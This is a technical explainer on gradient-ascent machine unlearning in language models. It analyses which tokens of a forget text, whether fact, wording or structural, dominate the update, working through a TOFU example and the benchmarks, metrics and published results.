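# Which tokens of a forget text dominate gradient-ascent unlearning updates

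## Gradient ascent on a forget text, token by token

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. Language models can repeat a private address or a copyrighted page word for word, and retraining one from scratch without the offending text costs too much to do on request. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method for such models, runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text, making the model less likely to produce it. Researchers call the texts to be unlearned the forget set, and the texts on which behaviour should stay unchanged the retain set.

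Most of the words in a forget text are harmless. A sentence that reveals somebody's address also contains "the", "at" and a full stop, and plain gradient ascent pushes down the probability of all these tokens. Finding out which tokens contribute most to the update requires separating it into each token's contribution.

### One gradient per token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Optometrist" may fall into several, the first of them "Opt"). Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of these next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

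log p(y | x) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each term belongs to one position. It is the logarithm of the model's confidence there, meaning the probability that the model gives to the actual next token after reading the true text up to that point. Training raises the sum and gradient ascent lowers it. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, one plain step of size η on the model's parameters θ is

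θ ← θ − η Σᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each token contributes a gradient vector with one entry per model parameter, and the update step adds these vectors together. Their magnitudes differ, partly with the model's confidence at each position, but the formula doesn't distinguish the tokens that someone wants the model to forget from the rest of the text.

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) brought gradient-ascent unlearning to language models by negating the training objective. The team tested it on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, using 200-token passages known to be fairly easy to extract, from sources including program code, licences and Wikipedia. They counted a passage as forgotten once two memorisation scores on it had dropped to the average for text the model had never seen. The larger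 models lost little or nothing on general benchmarks. Forgetting many passages at once did substantial damage, but forgetting them in successive chunks reduced it.

Later work seldom uses the bare method. The common variant adds ordinary training on the retain set and minimises

L = L_retain + λ · log p(forget text)

where λ sets how hard to push. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, call the version with λ = 1 Gradient Difference, and pair each forget example with a randomly drawn retain example. It did better than gradient ascent alone in their runs, without being good. Several of their unlearned models produced gibberish after two passes over the data, and one, when asked about an author's plans, trailed off into "running running running".

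Jang and colleagues sum the loss over a passage, while Maini and colleagues divide it by the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by length makes a token in a six-token answer weigh five times as much as one in a thirty-token answer. Within a single answer, the tokens' relative weights are the same under either rule.

### TOFU and an example

Most of the token-level results come from TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. GPT-4 wrote all the pairs from preset attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10% of the authors, which is 40, 200 or 400 pairs. Because the authors are invented, a second model fine-tuned only on the other pairs shows how a model behaves when it has never learned the facts. Real deployments almost never have such a reference.

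The other benchmarks cover less artificial material:

- *RWKU* (2024) takes 200 famous people as targets and has 13,131 probes for knowledge that models picked up in pretraining.
- WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, including a biology set and a cybersecurity set.
- The forget texts of *MUSE* (2024) are news articles or books, and GPT-4 wrote its knowledge questions so that a short span copied from the text answers each one.

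The models in this work are small by current standards, mostly between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

The running example is a TOFU pair with the question "Which genre did the Bahraini author, Aysha Al-Hashim, mostly write in?" and the answer "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired." Only two of the answer's twelve words are informative. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) marks those two, "Love Inspired", as informative and treats the rest as structural. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) makes a similar distinction and describes structural tokens as those a model would often generate even without exposure to the forget data.

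The word "predominantly" doesn't fit well into a two-way split. It conveys no fact about Aysha Al-Hashim, but a model that had never seen this sentence might well have written "mostly" or "mainly" instead. Yüce and colleagues find the same thing in a longer answer about the professions of an author's parents, where the model is uncertain at "respectable", "both" and "had", although none of these words names a job. It seems better to give such tokens their own category.

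| Kind of token | In the example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Love, Inspired | They answer the question |
| Wording | predominantly | "Mostly" or "mainly" would state the same fact |
| Structural | author, Aysha, Al-Hashim, wrote, in, the, genre, of, full stop | The question or the grammar largely supplies them |

The table omits "Bahraini" because the word fits all three rows. Repeating it looks structural, since the question already contains it. It is also a choice of wording, since the answer could have opened with "Aysha" or "She" instead. And it states Aysha's nationality, which the model is supposed to forget because the TOFU task is to forget everything about her. The same word could be the answer in another of her twenty question-answer pairs, so the label depends on the question as well as the token. Yüce and colleagues concede that a strict separation may hold only approximately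 in natural language.

The proportions in the example are also partly an artefact of the prompt. GPT-4 was instructed to write detailed, self-contained answers and to include the author's full name in every question, which encourages answers that repeat the name. A private e-mail or a page of source code would have different proportions.

### Three meanings of "dominate"

The claim that some tokens dominate the update can mean at least three things. Here, gᵢ is the gradient of token i, and G is the sum of these gradients over all tokens of the text.

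In the simplest sense, the token whose gradient has the largest norm, ‖gᵢ‖, dominates. This norm is easy to measure, but we can infer little from it about the sum of the token gradients.

A token's share of the summed update is gᵢ · G / ‖G‖², which depends on the direction of its gradient as well as the length. The shares add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two fact tokens have gradients of length 1 and ten other tokens have gradients of length 0.3. The ten add up to a vector of length 3 if they all point the same way, but only about 0.95 if they are at right angles to one another. The two fact tokens can reach at most 2. A token's share is negative when its gradient points more than 90 degrees away from G.

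People usually care about the update's effect, meaning how the model behaves after the step. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimates this with the G-effect, the dot product between the gradient of the unlearning objective and the gradient of a performance measure R, such as the loss on other texts. To a first approximation, a small step changes R by −η times this product. Because the objective's gradient is a sum over tokens, the estimate also splits into per-token terms gᵢ · ∇R. A token can therefore have a large share of G but barely affect a given ability, if that ability is insensitive to changes along the token's gradient. Another token may contribute little to G but concentrate its damage on one ability.

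Wang and colleagues applied the measure to gradient ascent on the 5% TOFU split with Llama-2-7B. The effect on the forget set fell to about −3.5 × 10⁵, and the effect on all other data also became negative, with a similar scale and trend, so unlearning was accompanied by collateral harm. These totals do not show which tokens were responsible.

The three meanings can diverge further in practice. Most of these experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, so the step the model takes is not exactly proportional to G. Koh and colleagues also point out that, during generation, a small change in an early token's probability can change the whole answer. If "Bahraini" is no longer the most likely first token, the model continues from a different beginning and may or may not still produce "Love Inspired".

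### How to tell whether the fact has gone

Extraction strength measures how much of the original answer the model still produces by itself. The tester gives the model the question and the first k tokens of the true answer, and lets it continue by always taking the most likely token. If k* is the smallest k after which the model completes the answer exactly, and T is the number of tokens in it, then

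extraction strength = 1 − k*/T

If each word of the example and the full stop count as one token, T = 13. A model that recites the sentence from the question alone scores 1. A model that also needs the first four words scores 1 − 4/13, or about 0.69. If no partial prefix works, k* equals T and the score is 0.

High extraction strength is good evidence that the model still remembers the text, but low extraction strength is weak evidence of forgetting, because the match must be exact to the last token. A model that always writes "novels" after "Love Inspired", where the original has a full stop, scores 0 even though it reveals the secret every time. Yüce and colleagues describe this flaw and treat extraction strength as a lower bound on memorisation.

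TOFU's own measure, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the one that never saw the forget set. It starts from the Truth Ratio, computed for each question:

Truth Ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of a paraphrased correct answer

with every probability adjusted for length. For an author of historical fiction, the paraphrase might be "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a wrong answer would put "Romance" in the last place. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distributions of this ratio in the two models, and forget quality is the p-value. Above 0.05, the test cannot tell them apart.

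Because the test scores a paraphrase of the answer, it can catch a model that has suppressed only the original wording. It can also catch one that has overshot and rates the truth as less plausible than an untouched model would. But the question keeps its original form, and the result describes the forget set as a whole, so the test can miss a few surviving facts. Its power also depends heavily on the number of questions. By the usual large-sample formula, two distributions over 40 questions must differ by about 0.30 at their widest gap for the p-value to fall below 0.05, while over 400 questions 0.10 is enough. A pass on 40 questions is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. In Koh and colleagues' results, Llama-3.2-1B before any unlearning had a p-value of about 0.001 on the 1% split and about 10⁻²¹ on the 10% split. On the 1% split, gradient ascent passed comfortably with Llama-3.2-1B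 and 3B (p about 0.58) and failed with Llama-2-7B (about 0.007).

Model utility measures how well the model performs on material it was not meant to forget. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores: answer probability, word overlap with the reference answer and a rescaled Truth Ratio, each taken on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on general world facts. A harmonic mean drops close to zero if any one score does, so model utility is sensitive to a collapse in one area. It includes nothing from the forget set, so it cannot show whether the model has forgotten a fact. It also does not cover the model's writing outside these three sets of questions.

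Unlike the two TOFU measures, judge-based paraphrase scores are designed to test the model on reworded questions. Yüce and colleagues, who adapt a protocol from Singh and colleagues (2025), give the model several paraphrases of each forget question and have a second language model grade every reply against the true answer. They repeat this with a few retain-set pairs placed before the question, in case related material helps the model recall the fact, and keep the worst result. They call the relative drop from the original model's score "forget quality", which is also TOFU's name for its unrelated p-value. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 96% of 440 replies.

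These scores catch the "Love Inspired novels" case that extraction strength misses. A full evaluation pass costs roughly $180 in judge fees, and Yüce and colleagues ran each final evaluation only once. A low score means that these particular questions did not elicit the fact, though another prompt might. It may also mean that the model no longer produces coherent text. JensUn, a method built on a different loss, reached 98% on this scale for the 10% TOFU split, but its replies to ordinary instructions became highly repetitive and won only 11% of comparisons with the original model.

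Driving the score to zero can also go too far. Koh and colleagues tested a 1B model that had never seen the forget authors, and it still gave the fact tokens an average probability of about 0.4 when given the true text before them. Some invented facts are easy to guess from context, and a model that can no longer guess them has lost more than what it learned from the forget set.

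## How large each token's gradient is before unlearning starts

A model that has memorised a text predicts most of its tokens with high confidence, and confidently predicted tokens have small gradients. The small gradients follow from the softmax, the model's last step, which turns raw scores into probabilities.

### The gradient at the output

At each position the model computes one score for every token v in its vocabulary. Researchers call this score a logit and write it z_v. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

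p_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

The log-probability of the actual next token y is therefore

log p_y = z_y − log Σᵤ exp(z_u)

Raising z_y a little raises the first term by the same amount. Raising any logit z_v, including z_y itself, also raises the second term, at the rate exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u), which is just p_v. Subtracting one from the other gives

∂ log p_y / ∂z_y = 1 − p_y

∂ log p_y / ∂z_v = −p_v, for every other token v

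Gradient ascent moves against this gradient, so if it could adjust the logits directly, it would lower the actual token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and raise each alternative's logit in proportion to that alternative's current probability. Suppose the actual token is "Love" and the model gives it a probability of 0.80, "Romance" 0.15 and everything else 0.05. The gradient's entry for "Love" is then 0.20, the entry for "Romance" is −0.15, and the remaining entries add up to −0.05.

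The length of this vector is

√((1 − p_y)² + Σ p_v²), summing over the alternatives v

The probabilities of the alternatives add up to 1 − p_y, but the sum of their squares depends on how the model distributes them. This sum is largest when a single alternative has all the remaining probability, which makes the gradient's length √2 (1 − p_y). It is smallest when all N − 1 alternatives are equally likely, which makes the length √(N/(N − 1)) (1 − p_y). With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, √(N/(N − 1)) is practically 1, so the length is between about 1 − p_y and 1.41 (1 − p_y). Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove both bounds in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* for reinforcement learning, which uses the same log-probability gradient.

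A token's logit coefficient is 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to that token. The coefficient is 0.01 when p_y is 0.99 and 0.30 when p_y is 0.70.

Wang and colleagues write the same gradient as (1/p_y) ∇p_y. As the confidence p_y falls, 1/p_y grows without limit, but ∇p_y shrinks. At the logits, the entry of ∇p_y for the actual token is p_y (1 − p_y), so p_y cancels and leaves 1 − p_y. The full logit gradient for any token has length at most √2.

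### From the logits to the parameters

Unlearning changes the logits only by changing the model's parameters. Backpropagation converts the logit gradient into a parameter gradient by multiplying it by a matrix that describes how each logit responds to each parameter. This matrix depends on the preceding text, so it differs between positions.

The conversion is simplest in the output layer, which multiplies a hidden vector h, the model's internal summary of the text so far, by a weight matrix W to produce the logits. The gradient for W is exactly ‖h‖ times as long as the logit gradient. Llama models normalise h just before this step, so ‖h‖ varies little between positions, and 1 − p_y nearly determines the size of the gradient for W.

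Below the output layer, the identity of the alternatives starts to matter. Each token has its own row in W, which we can call its output vector. If one rival token r has all the remaining probability, the gradient that reaches the hidden vector is

(1 − p_y)(w_y − w_r)

where w_y and w_r are the output vectors of the actual token and the rival. Two words with similar output vectors therefore produce a small gradient even if the model hesitates between them. "Predominantly" and "mostly" might well have more similar vectors than "Love" and "Historical", in which case the wording token would contribute less than its coefficient suggests. This is speculation, since nobody seems to have checked it on forget texts.

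Yang, Luo and colleagues extend their bounds to every layer. They assume that each layer stretches or shrinks a gradient by a factor between two positive constants, and conclude that the size of the gradient at any layer's activations lies between two multiples of 1 − p_y. They describe the assumption as unrestrictive, but the bounds can be very loose because the constants multiply across layers. If each of 30 layers could scale a gradient by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, two tokens that the model predicts with equal confidence could have gradients that differ by a factor of about 400.

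The lower bound also fails for some logit gradients. The output layer turns a few thousand hidden values into tens of thousands of logits, so some nonzero logit gradients become zero when backpropagated through it, which the lower bound rules out.

So the size of a token's parameter gradient depends on 1 − p, but not only on it. It is still fairly safe to conclude that very confidently predicted tokens have smaller gradients than less confidently predicted ones. For a token predicted at 0.99 to match one predicted at 0.70, the rest of the network would have to amplify its gradient 20 to 40 times as much as the other token's. That is possible, but there would have to be a specific reason for it.

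### Do function words dominate?

The standard unlearning loss gives every token's log-probability the same weight, but a token's gradient is smaller when the model predicts that token more confidently. The model usually predicts articles and punctuation very well, and Koh and colleagues start their own method from this predictability. Papers that propose token-level unlearning often begin by criticizing the standard method for concentrating on function words. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, write that uninformative tokens such as punctuation and articles "receive the same optimization pressure" as the tokens that carry knowledge, which is true of their weights in the loss but not of their gradients unless the model is equally confident about all the tokens.

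The running example illustrates this for a whole answer. A tokeniser would split the unusual names in "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired" into several pieces, so suppose the answer has 19 tokens. Sixteen are structural, counting the pieces of "Bahraini" among them for simplicity. Using invented probabilities, the model gives each structural token 0.99, "predominantly" 0.70, "Love" 0.80 and "Inspired" 0.97. "Inspired" has a higher probability than "Love" because the first word of a name usually makes the second easy to predict.

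| Kind of token | Number | Confidence | Sum of 1 − p | Share if all gradients align | Share if all are at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 16 | 0.99 each | 0.16 | 23% | 1% |
| Wording | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 43% | 68% |
| Fact | 2 | 0.80 and 0.97 | 0.23 | 33% | 31% |

The coefficients sum to 0.69. Structural tokens make up 84% of the answer but only 23% of this total. The adverb "predominantly" alone accounts for 43%, more than the two fact tokens together, so on these numbers the first update acts most strongly on that word.

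Adding up coefficients treats all the gradients as pointing the same way. If they are all at right angles to one another, each token's share is proportional to the squared length of its gradient, and the structural tokens' combined share falls to about 1%. If the structural gradients line up with one another but with no others, their share is 16%.

The simple sum also leaves out the factor of up to 1.41 that depends on the alternative tokens, the uneven amplification by the rest of the network, and how much a token's gradient harms other abilities. It covers only a single answer, but a token such as "the" recurs in hundreds of forget texts, and its small contributions can add up when they point the same way.

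Even within one answer, the structural tokens' total depends heavily on how confident the model is. At a confidence of 0.95 each, their coefficients would add up to 0.80 and their share would be 60%. At 0.999 each, their share would be 3%. Their total would equal that of the two fact tokens at a confidence of about 0.986, just below the 0.99 in the example. A well-predicted function word therefore contributes little by itself, but all the function words in an answer may together contribute a large share.

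The same arithmetic matters for Wu and Zhou's theoretical argument, which divides each token's gradient into a useful part that removes the target knowledge and noise that harms everything else. Their theorem bounds the total noise by a sum over tokens, each weighted by the squared size of its noise. They conclude that selecting the K of T tokens that carry the knowledge improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor on the order of T/K, provided that the other tokens dominate the noise.

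Dropping the sixteen structural tokens in the example may help very little, even though the T/K ratio of 19/2, or 9.5, suggests a large benefit. If the noise scales with 1 − p and is uncorrelated across tokens, "predominantly" supplies 98% of the squared noise from the non-fact tokens, so nearly all the benefit would come from dropping that one word. Wu and Zhou assume the sizes of the per-token signal and noise rather than measure them. Their method may still work, since it can also exclude wording tokens, but the theorem gives no reason to think that punctuation causes the problem.

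### How confident models are about the facts

In the example, the two fact tokens have an average confidence of 0.885, which is lower than measured values. Koh and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on all of TOFU, gave the fact tokens of the 10% forget split a mean probability of 0.957 before unlearning. For the 3B model, the mean was 0.985. Because the coefficient is 1 − p, the mean coefficients were 0.043 and 0.015.

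If both fact tokens in the example had the 1B model's average, their share of the summed coefficients would fall from 33% to 16%. With the 3B model's average, it would fall to 6%. Both figures keep the invented confidences for the other tokens. A larger model would probably predict those tokens better too, so only the direction of the change is informative.

The fact tokens' coefficients are small because the model learned the facts during fine-tuning. In the 1B model that had not been trained on the forget authors, the same tokens had a mean coefficient of 0.585, nearly 14 times as large. Plain gradient ascent therefore has the weakest effect on the facts the model has learned best.

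In *CE-U*, Yang (2025) treats this as a basic defect of gradient ascent and proposes a loss whose gradient at the actual token's logit is proportional to p instead of 1 − p. However, Yang's own experiments use AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. If all the gradients are small by the same factor, the steps are about as large as usual. A fact token's influence on the update therefore depends on how its gradient compares with the others in the same step, including those from the retain set when the method uses one.

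An average confidence of 0.957 is also consistent with much lower confidence on a few fact tokens. Names and titles often consist of several tokens, and the model may have low confidence only on the first. In an answer about somebody's profession, for example, "ometrist" is easy to predict after "Opt". Most of a fact's gradient could then come from the token that first distinguishes the answer from other possible answers, and almost none from the tokens after it.

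### Whether uncertainty picks out the facts

Plain gradient ascent would initially act most strongly on fact tokens if the model were less confident about them than about all other tokens. Testing this requires someone to decide which tokens count as fact tokens.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, labelled the important tokens in TOFU by hand. Four members of the team reviewed each item, and a label counted as accurate if at least half of them agreed. For every key token, the team then calculated

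K = M/N

where M is the token's rank when all N tokens of the answer are in order from most to least likely. A value near 1 means that the token is among the least likely in its answer. Key tokens became more frequent towards that end of the scale, and the team concluded that low likelihood could stand in for the manual labels.

This supports the idea that facts tend to have larger coefficients, but it is weak evidence about the first update because the team pooled the ranks over the entire training run. Unlearning lowers the likelihood of the tokens it acts on, so the pattern mixes the model's initial uncertainty with the effects of training.

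The labels also cover more than facts. One TOFU question asks how an author would advise aspiring writers on leadership, and the key words in the answer include "draw lessons from", "own experiences", "acknowledge" and "appreciate". Another answer has "fresh" and "welcome view" among its key words. A different writer could easily have worded the same content differently, so many of these count as wording tokens here. Models tend to be unsure about wording, so this overlap could explain part of the link between key tokens and low likelihood.

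Koh and colleagues used the same labels on the 10% split to measure how well 1 − p separates key tokens from the rest. The AUC was 0.66, meaning that a randomly chosen key token had a higher 1 − p than a randomly chosen other token about 66% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

They evaluate 1 − p as a possible loss weight, but plain gradient ascent already has 1 − p as its logit coefficient. The AUC of 0.66 therefore also implies that, before unlearning starts, gradient ascent pushes harder on a randomly chosen key token's logit than on a randomly chosen other token's about two times in three. They do not discuss this implication, which is inferred here from the formula and the measured AUC. It applies to the logits, not the parameters, and because an AUC depends only on rankings, it does not show what share of the update the key tokens account for.

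The coefficients separate fact tokens from other tokens much more cleanly in the invented example than in real answers. Each of the example's two fact tokens has a larger coefficient than every structural token and a smaller one than "predominantly", so the fact token has the larger coefficient in 32 of the 34 pairs, for an AUC of 0.94. Real answers must contain more facts that the model predicts confidently, more uncertain words that aren't facts, or both. In Koh and colleagues' histograms, the values of 1 − p for key tokens are widely spread and overlap with those of the other tokens. When they shaded the words of the actual Aysha Al-Hashim answer by 1 − p, "Love Inspired" did not stand out as the single important phrase.

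Errors in the labels also affect the AUC. Koh and colleagues needed a parser to recover the labelled words from a file without spaces, and fixed some of the parser's mistakes by hand. In one answer, where the labels were out of order, the parser reduced "father" and "mother" to "ther" and "the". The labels also mark every piece of a phrase, including those the model can predict once it has seen the beginning, so a score that perfectly located the point where the answer branches off would still get an AUC below 1.

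As a check, the team prompted a fine-tuned model to shorten each answer to a single phrase and used the words of that phrase as labels. Both methods pick "Love Inspired" in the running example. With the automatic labels, the AUC of 1 − p fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Koh and colleagues trust the manual labels more because some of the generated phrases left out parts of the answer. But the generated phrases are often closer to the bare fact. One was "Waiter/Waitress, Optometrist", where the annotators had also marked "mother" and "father". The AUC may be higher on the manual labels partly because they include more wording tokens. With either set of labels, gradient ascent starts by weighting the factual tokens at most moderately more than the rest.

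### Measured gradient norms

The direct test would be to compute each token's parameter gradient and measure its length. Researchers have done this in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and training raises or lowers the probability of their tokens depending on a reward. Each token contributes the gradient of its log-probability times a weight. When the weight is negative, the update is a form of gradient ascent.

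Yang, Luo and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on logic puzzles and sorted the tokens into four bands by their probability, p. Averaged over ten batches, the gradient norm across all the model's parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p. In theory, the network can amplify some tokens' gradients far more than others', but this did not obscure the relationship in the averages. Individual tokens within a band may still have varied a lot.

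The same team also updated the model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, and the resulting changes in token probabilities closely matched those from the full update. An update using only tokens above 0.75 gave a very different pattern. The probabilities of high-probability tokens even changed more when the update excluded those tokens than when it used only them. If unlearning works similarly, a function word's probability can rise or fall mainly because of gradients from other, lower-probability words.

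The pattern depends on the loss. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning, low-probability tokens have much larger gradients when Qwen2.5-7B trains on answers it has just written. As the model moves further from the version that wrote the answers, high-probability tokens come to dominate. Clipping causes this reversal. It removes a token's gradient once the token's probability has changed too much, and it mostly affects low-probability tokens. Plain gradient ascent has no clipping, so this reversal should not occur there.

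Forget texts also differ from these training data. Before unlearning, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B in Yang, Wang and colleagues' experiments had an extraction strength of about 0.86 on the forget answers. A model that can recite the answers this well will rarely give one of their tokens a probability below 0.25. Nearly all the tokens would therefore fall into the highest of the four bands, and the reinforcement-learning averages don't show differences within that band, such as the one between a function word at 0.99 and a fact token at 0.957.

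No one appears to have published parameter-gradient norms by token type for unlearning. Wang and colleagues break down their G-effect totals only by training step and by layer, with the largest effects in the shallow layers. Measuring the norms would take little compute. TOFU's 1% split has 40 answers of perhaps a few dozen tokens each, so one backward pass per token would mean one or two thousand passes through a billion-parameter model. The dot products between these gradients would also give each token's actual share of the update, which can't be calculated from 1 − p alone.

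## Why frequent words and templates can still steer the update

A token with a small gradient in each answer can still contribute a lot to the update over a whole forget set (up to 400 answers in TOFU) if it pushes the parameters in the same direction every time.

### How gradients add up across texts

Take one token from each of N texts and suppose that each has a gradient of length c. If r is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these gradients (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles), the length of their sum is

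c √(N + N(N − 1) r)

When all the gradients point the same way, this equals Nc. When their directions are unrelated, it is only √N c.

Suppose that a template token, such as the full stop, has a logit coefficient 1 − p of 0.02 in each of 400 texts, and that its gradients all point in the same direction. They sum to a magnitude of 400 × 0.02 = 8. If each text also contains a fact token with a coefficient of 0.4, twenty times as large, but the fact gradients point in random directions, their sum has a typical magnitude of √400 × 0.4, which is also 8. This calculation assumes equal Jacobian norms, so that equal coefficients give equally large parameter gradients.

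Under these assumptions, in a forget set of N answers, a template token needs only 1/√N of a fact token's coefficient to affect the update as much. This fraction is about a sixth for the 40 answers in TOFU's 1% split and a twentieth for the 400 in the 10% split, so templates matter more in larger forget sets.

Suppose we scale the Aysha Al-Hashim example up to 400 answers with the same invented confidences, and eight of the sixteen structural tokens recur in all of them, each with its own fixed gradient direction. If all other gradients remain at right angles, the structural tokens' share of the update's squared length rises from 1% to 71%, and the wording tokens' share falls from 68% to 20%.

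Training usually takes many small steps instead of one large one, but the same rule applies to their total if the gradients change little between steps. AdamW's rescaling may favour templates further. If template and fact tokens acted on separate parameters, the rescaling would cancel the twentyfold difference between their coefficients. After 400 steps of one text each, the template's parameters would have moved by about 400 step sizes and the facts' parameters by about 20. In practice, parameters receive both kinds of gradient, so the templates' advantage is probably much smaller.

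### When two tokens' gradients align

A weight matrix receives from each token a gradient that is the outer product of two vectors: the activation a entering the layer and the signal g that backpropagation returns to the layer's output. For two tokens i and j, the cosine similarity of the gradients is therefore

cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) × cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Both vectors have to be similar for the gradients to align.

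In the output layer, g is the logit gradient. If the same token occurs in two texts, its logit gradients have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, whatever probabilities the model gives to other tokens. Different tokens can have unrelated or even opposite logit gradients. If the model's only alternative to "Love" in one answer is "Romance", and the reverse holds in another answer, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. So in the output layer, the gradients of repeated words should align more than those of differing facts.

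In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) computed the weight gradient across the network for unlearning "Paris" after "The capital of France is" in Llama-3.2-1B. Its cosine similarity with the gradient for Madrid as the capital of Spain was 0.84. They describe this as unlearning Madrid "84% as strongly", which is right to a first approximation if the two gradients have the same length. For other kinds of facts, such as salt containing sodium or Mozart being Austrian, the similarity was between 0.04 and 0.12.

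The shared direction does not seem to come from the answer token. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, an earlier progress report on the same line of work, found about 75% carry-over from unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" to "The capital of Italy is Rome", but none to the false statement "The capital of Italy is Paris", even though its answer token is also "Paris". It suggests that the model mostly forgets what "capital" means in this context.

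These results undermine the assumption that fact tokens have unrelated directions. With an average similarity of 0.08, the 400 fact tokens with a coefficient of 0.4 would sum to 46 instead of 8. Most of that sum would lie in a direction common to many facts, not in the parts that distinguish them. Even an average similarity of 0.0025 would make the common part as large as the rest. The measured values come from a few chosen facts, each compared only with the Paris fact, so 0.08 may be a poor estimate for TOFU. But TOFU's questions cover the same attributes for many authors, and two questions about genre may well overlap as the two capitals do.

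### Which repeated tokens matter

Some indirect evidence suggests that function words share a direction. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) computed the principal components of the activations entering Llama-3.2-3B's MLP layers, the feed-forward blocks that seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. These components are the directions in which the activations vary most across the forget texts. On WMDP's biology texts, one of the leading components in the first layer separated "the", "a" and "in" from "viruses", "viral" and "pathogens". In deeper layers, the leading components corresponded to topic words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks".

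Activations are only one of the two vectors in a gradient, but on Llama-3.1-8B the 50 leading directions of the summed weight gradient still overlapped by 65% with those of the activations. Actual updates also concentrated in the leading directions. Sondej and colleagues examined the part of each update that lay within the top 400. If that part were spread evenly, the top 50 would hold 12.5% of its squared length. For Gradient Difference, they held 27% to 37% in four layers of Llama-3.2-3B and 28% to 84% in four layers of Qwen3-8B.

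Directions common to many forget texts take up a disproportionate part of the update, but outside the first layer they seem to reflect the topic more than the grammar. The WMDP texts also differ from memorised TOFU answers. Llama-3.1-8B had a loss of 3.42 on the biology texts, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 3% if the loss is the usual per-token average. Function words in such texts may therefore have coefficients well above 0.02.

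Sondej and colleagues do not measure sentence openings, echoed names, chat-format markers or end-of-text tokens separately. For these, the coefficients and the number of repetitions give only a rough idea of what to expect:

- **Sentence openings** recur often, and the model has a real choice at the first word, since an answer can begin with the author's name, "The" or "She". Both properties increase their contribution.
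- **Echoed names** recur within an author. In TOFU's 10% split, each of 20 names could appear in 20 answers. If a name's gradients align within an author but not between authors, they sum to 20 × √20, or about 89 times the length of one gradient, compared with 400 for a fully shared token. If the model uses the same mechanism to copy any name from the question, the true figure could be closer to 400.
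- **Chat-format markers**, which separate the user's turn from the model's, occur in every conversation but leave almost no choice. At a confidence of 0.9999, their gradients sum to only 0.04 over 400 texts.
- **End-of-text tokens** also occur once per answer, if the training code includes them in the loss. Unlike a fixed marker, they compete with starting another sentence. At a confidence of 0.98 they would sum to 8, and pushing them down would make the model carry on after it should have stopped.

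A repeated token has the greatest effect on the update when the model is moderately unsure of it, so the most predictable tokens are not the main concern.

Sondej and Yang left the start-of-text token out of their unlearning loss because changing the model's activations there would disrupt every text, though they did not measure the effect. Their loss acts directly on activations, whereas plain gradient ascent has no term for this token because the model never has to predict it.

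A repeated template can also influence the update when the loss excludes its tokens. In the capitals experiment, Sondej and Yang took the loss only on the answer, so "The capital of" and "is" had no loss terms. These words still shaped the activations at the position where the model predicts "Paris" or "Madrid", and the gradients for the two answers overlapped by 84%.

### Answer length and averaging

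How the loss is averaged also affects how much the repeated tokens count. Suppose a batch has one answer of 6 tokens and another of 30, each with two fact tokens and one end-of-text token. Averaging within each answer and then across the two answers, instead of over all 36 tokens, lowers the long answer's share of the total weight from 83% to 50%. The fact tokens' share rises from 11% to 20% and the end-of-text tokens' share from 6% to 10%, because the filler in the long answer loses weight. These are shares of the weight in the loss, not of the gradient.

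Per-token averaging within a batch also gives a short answer less weight when it shares the batch with long ones. This could matter for mixed forget sets. In the RepSelect experiments, the sycophancy texts had a median length of about 296 tokens, while the medians of the other datasets were between 20 and 95. Sondej and colleagues did not compare averaging rules, so the size of the effect on forgetting is unclear.

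### How a retain loss opposes the shared part

If the retain set shares a template with the forget set, the retain loss in Gradient Difference raises the probability of the template tokens while gradient ascent lowers it. For example, if each forget answer is paired with one retain answer and a template token has a coefficient of 0.02 in both sets, the pushes over 400 pairs add up to 8 in each direction and cancel. The common part of the fact tokens' gradients also cancels if the retain set contains facts of the same kind.

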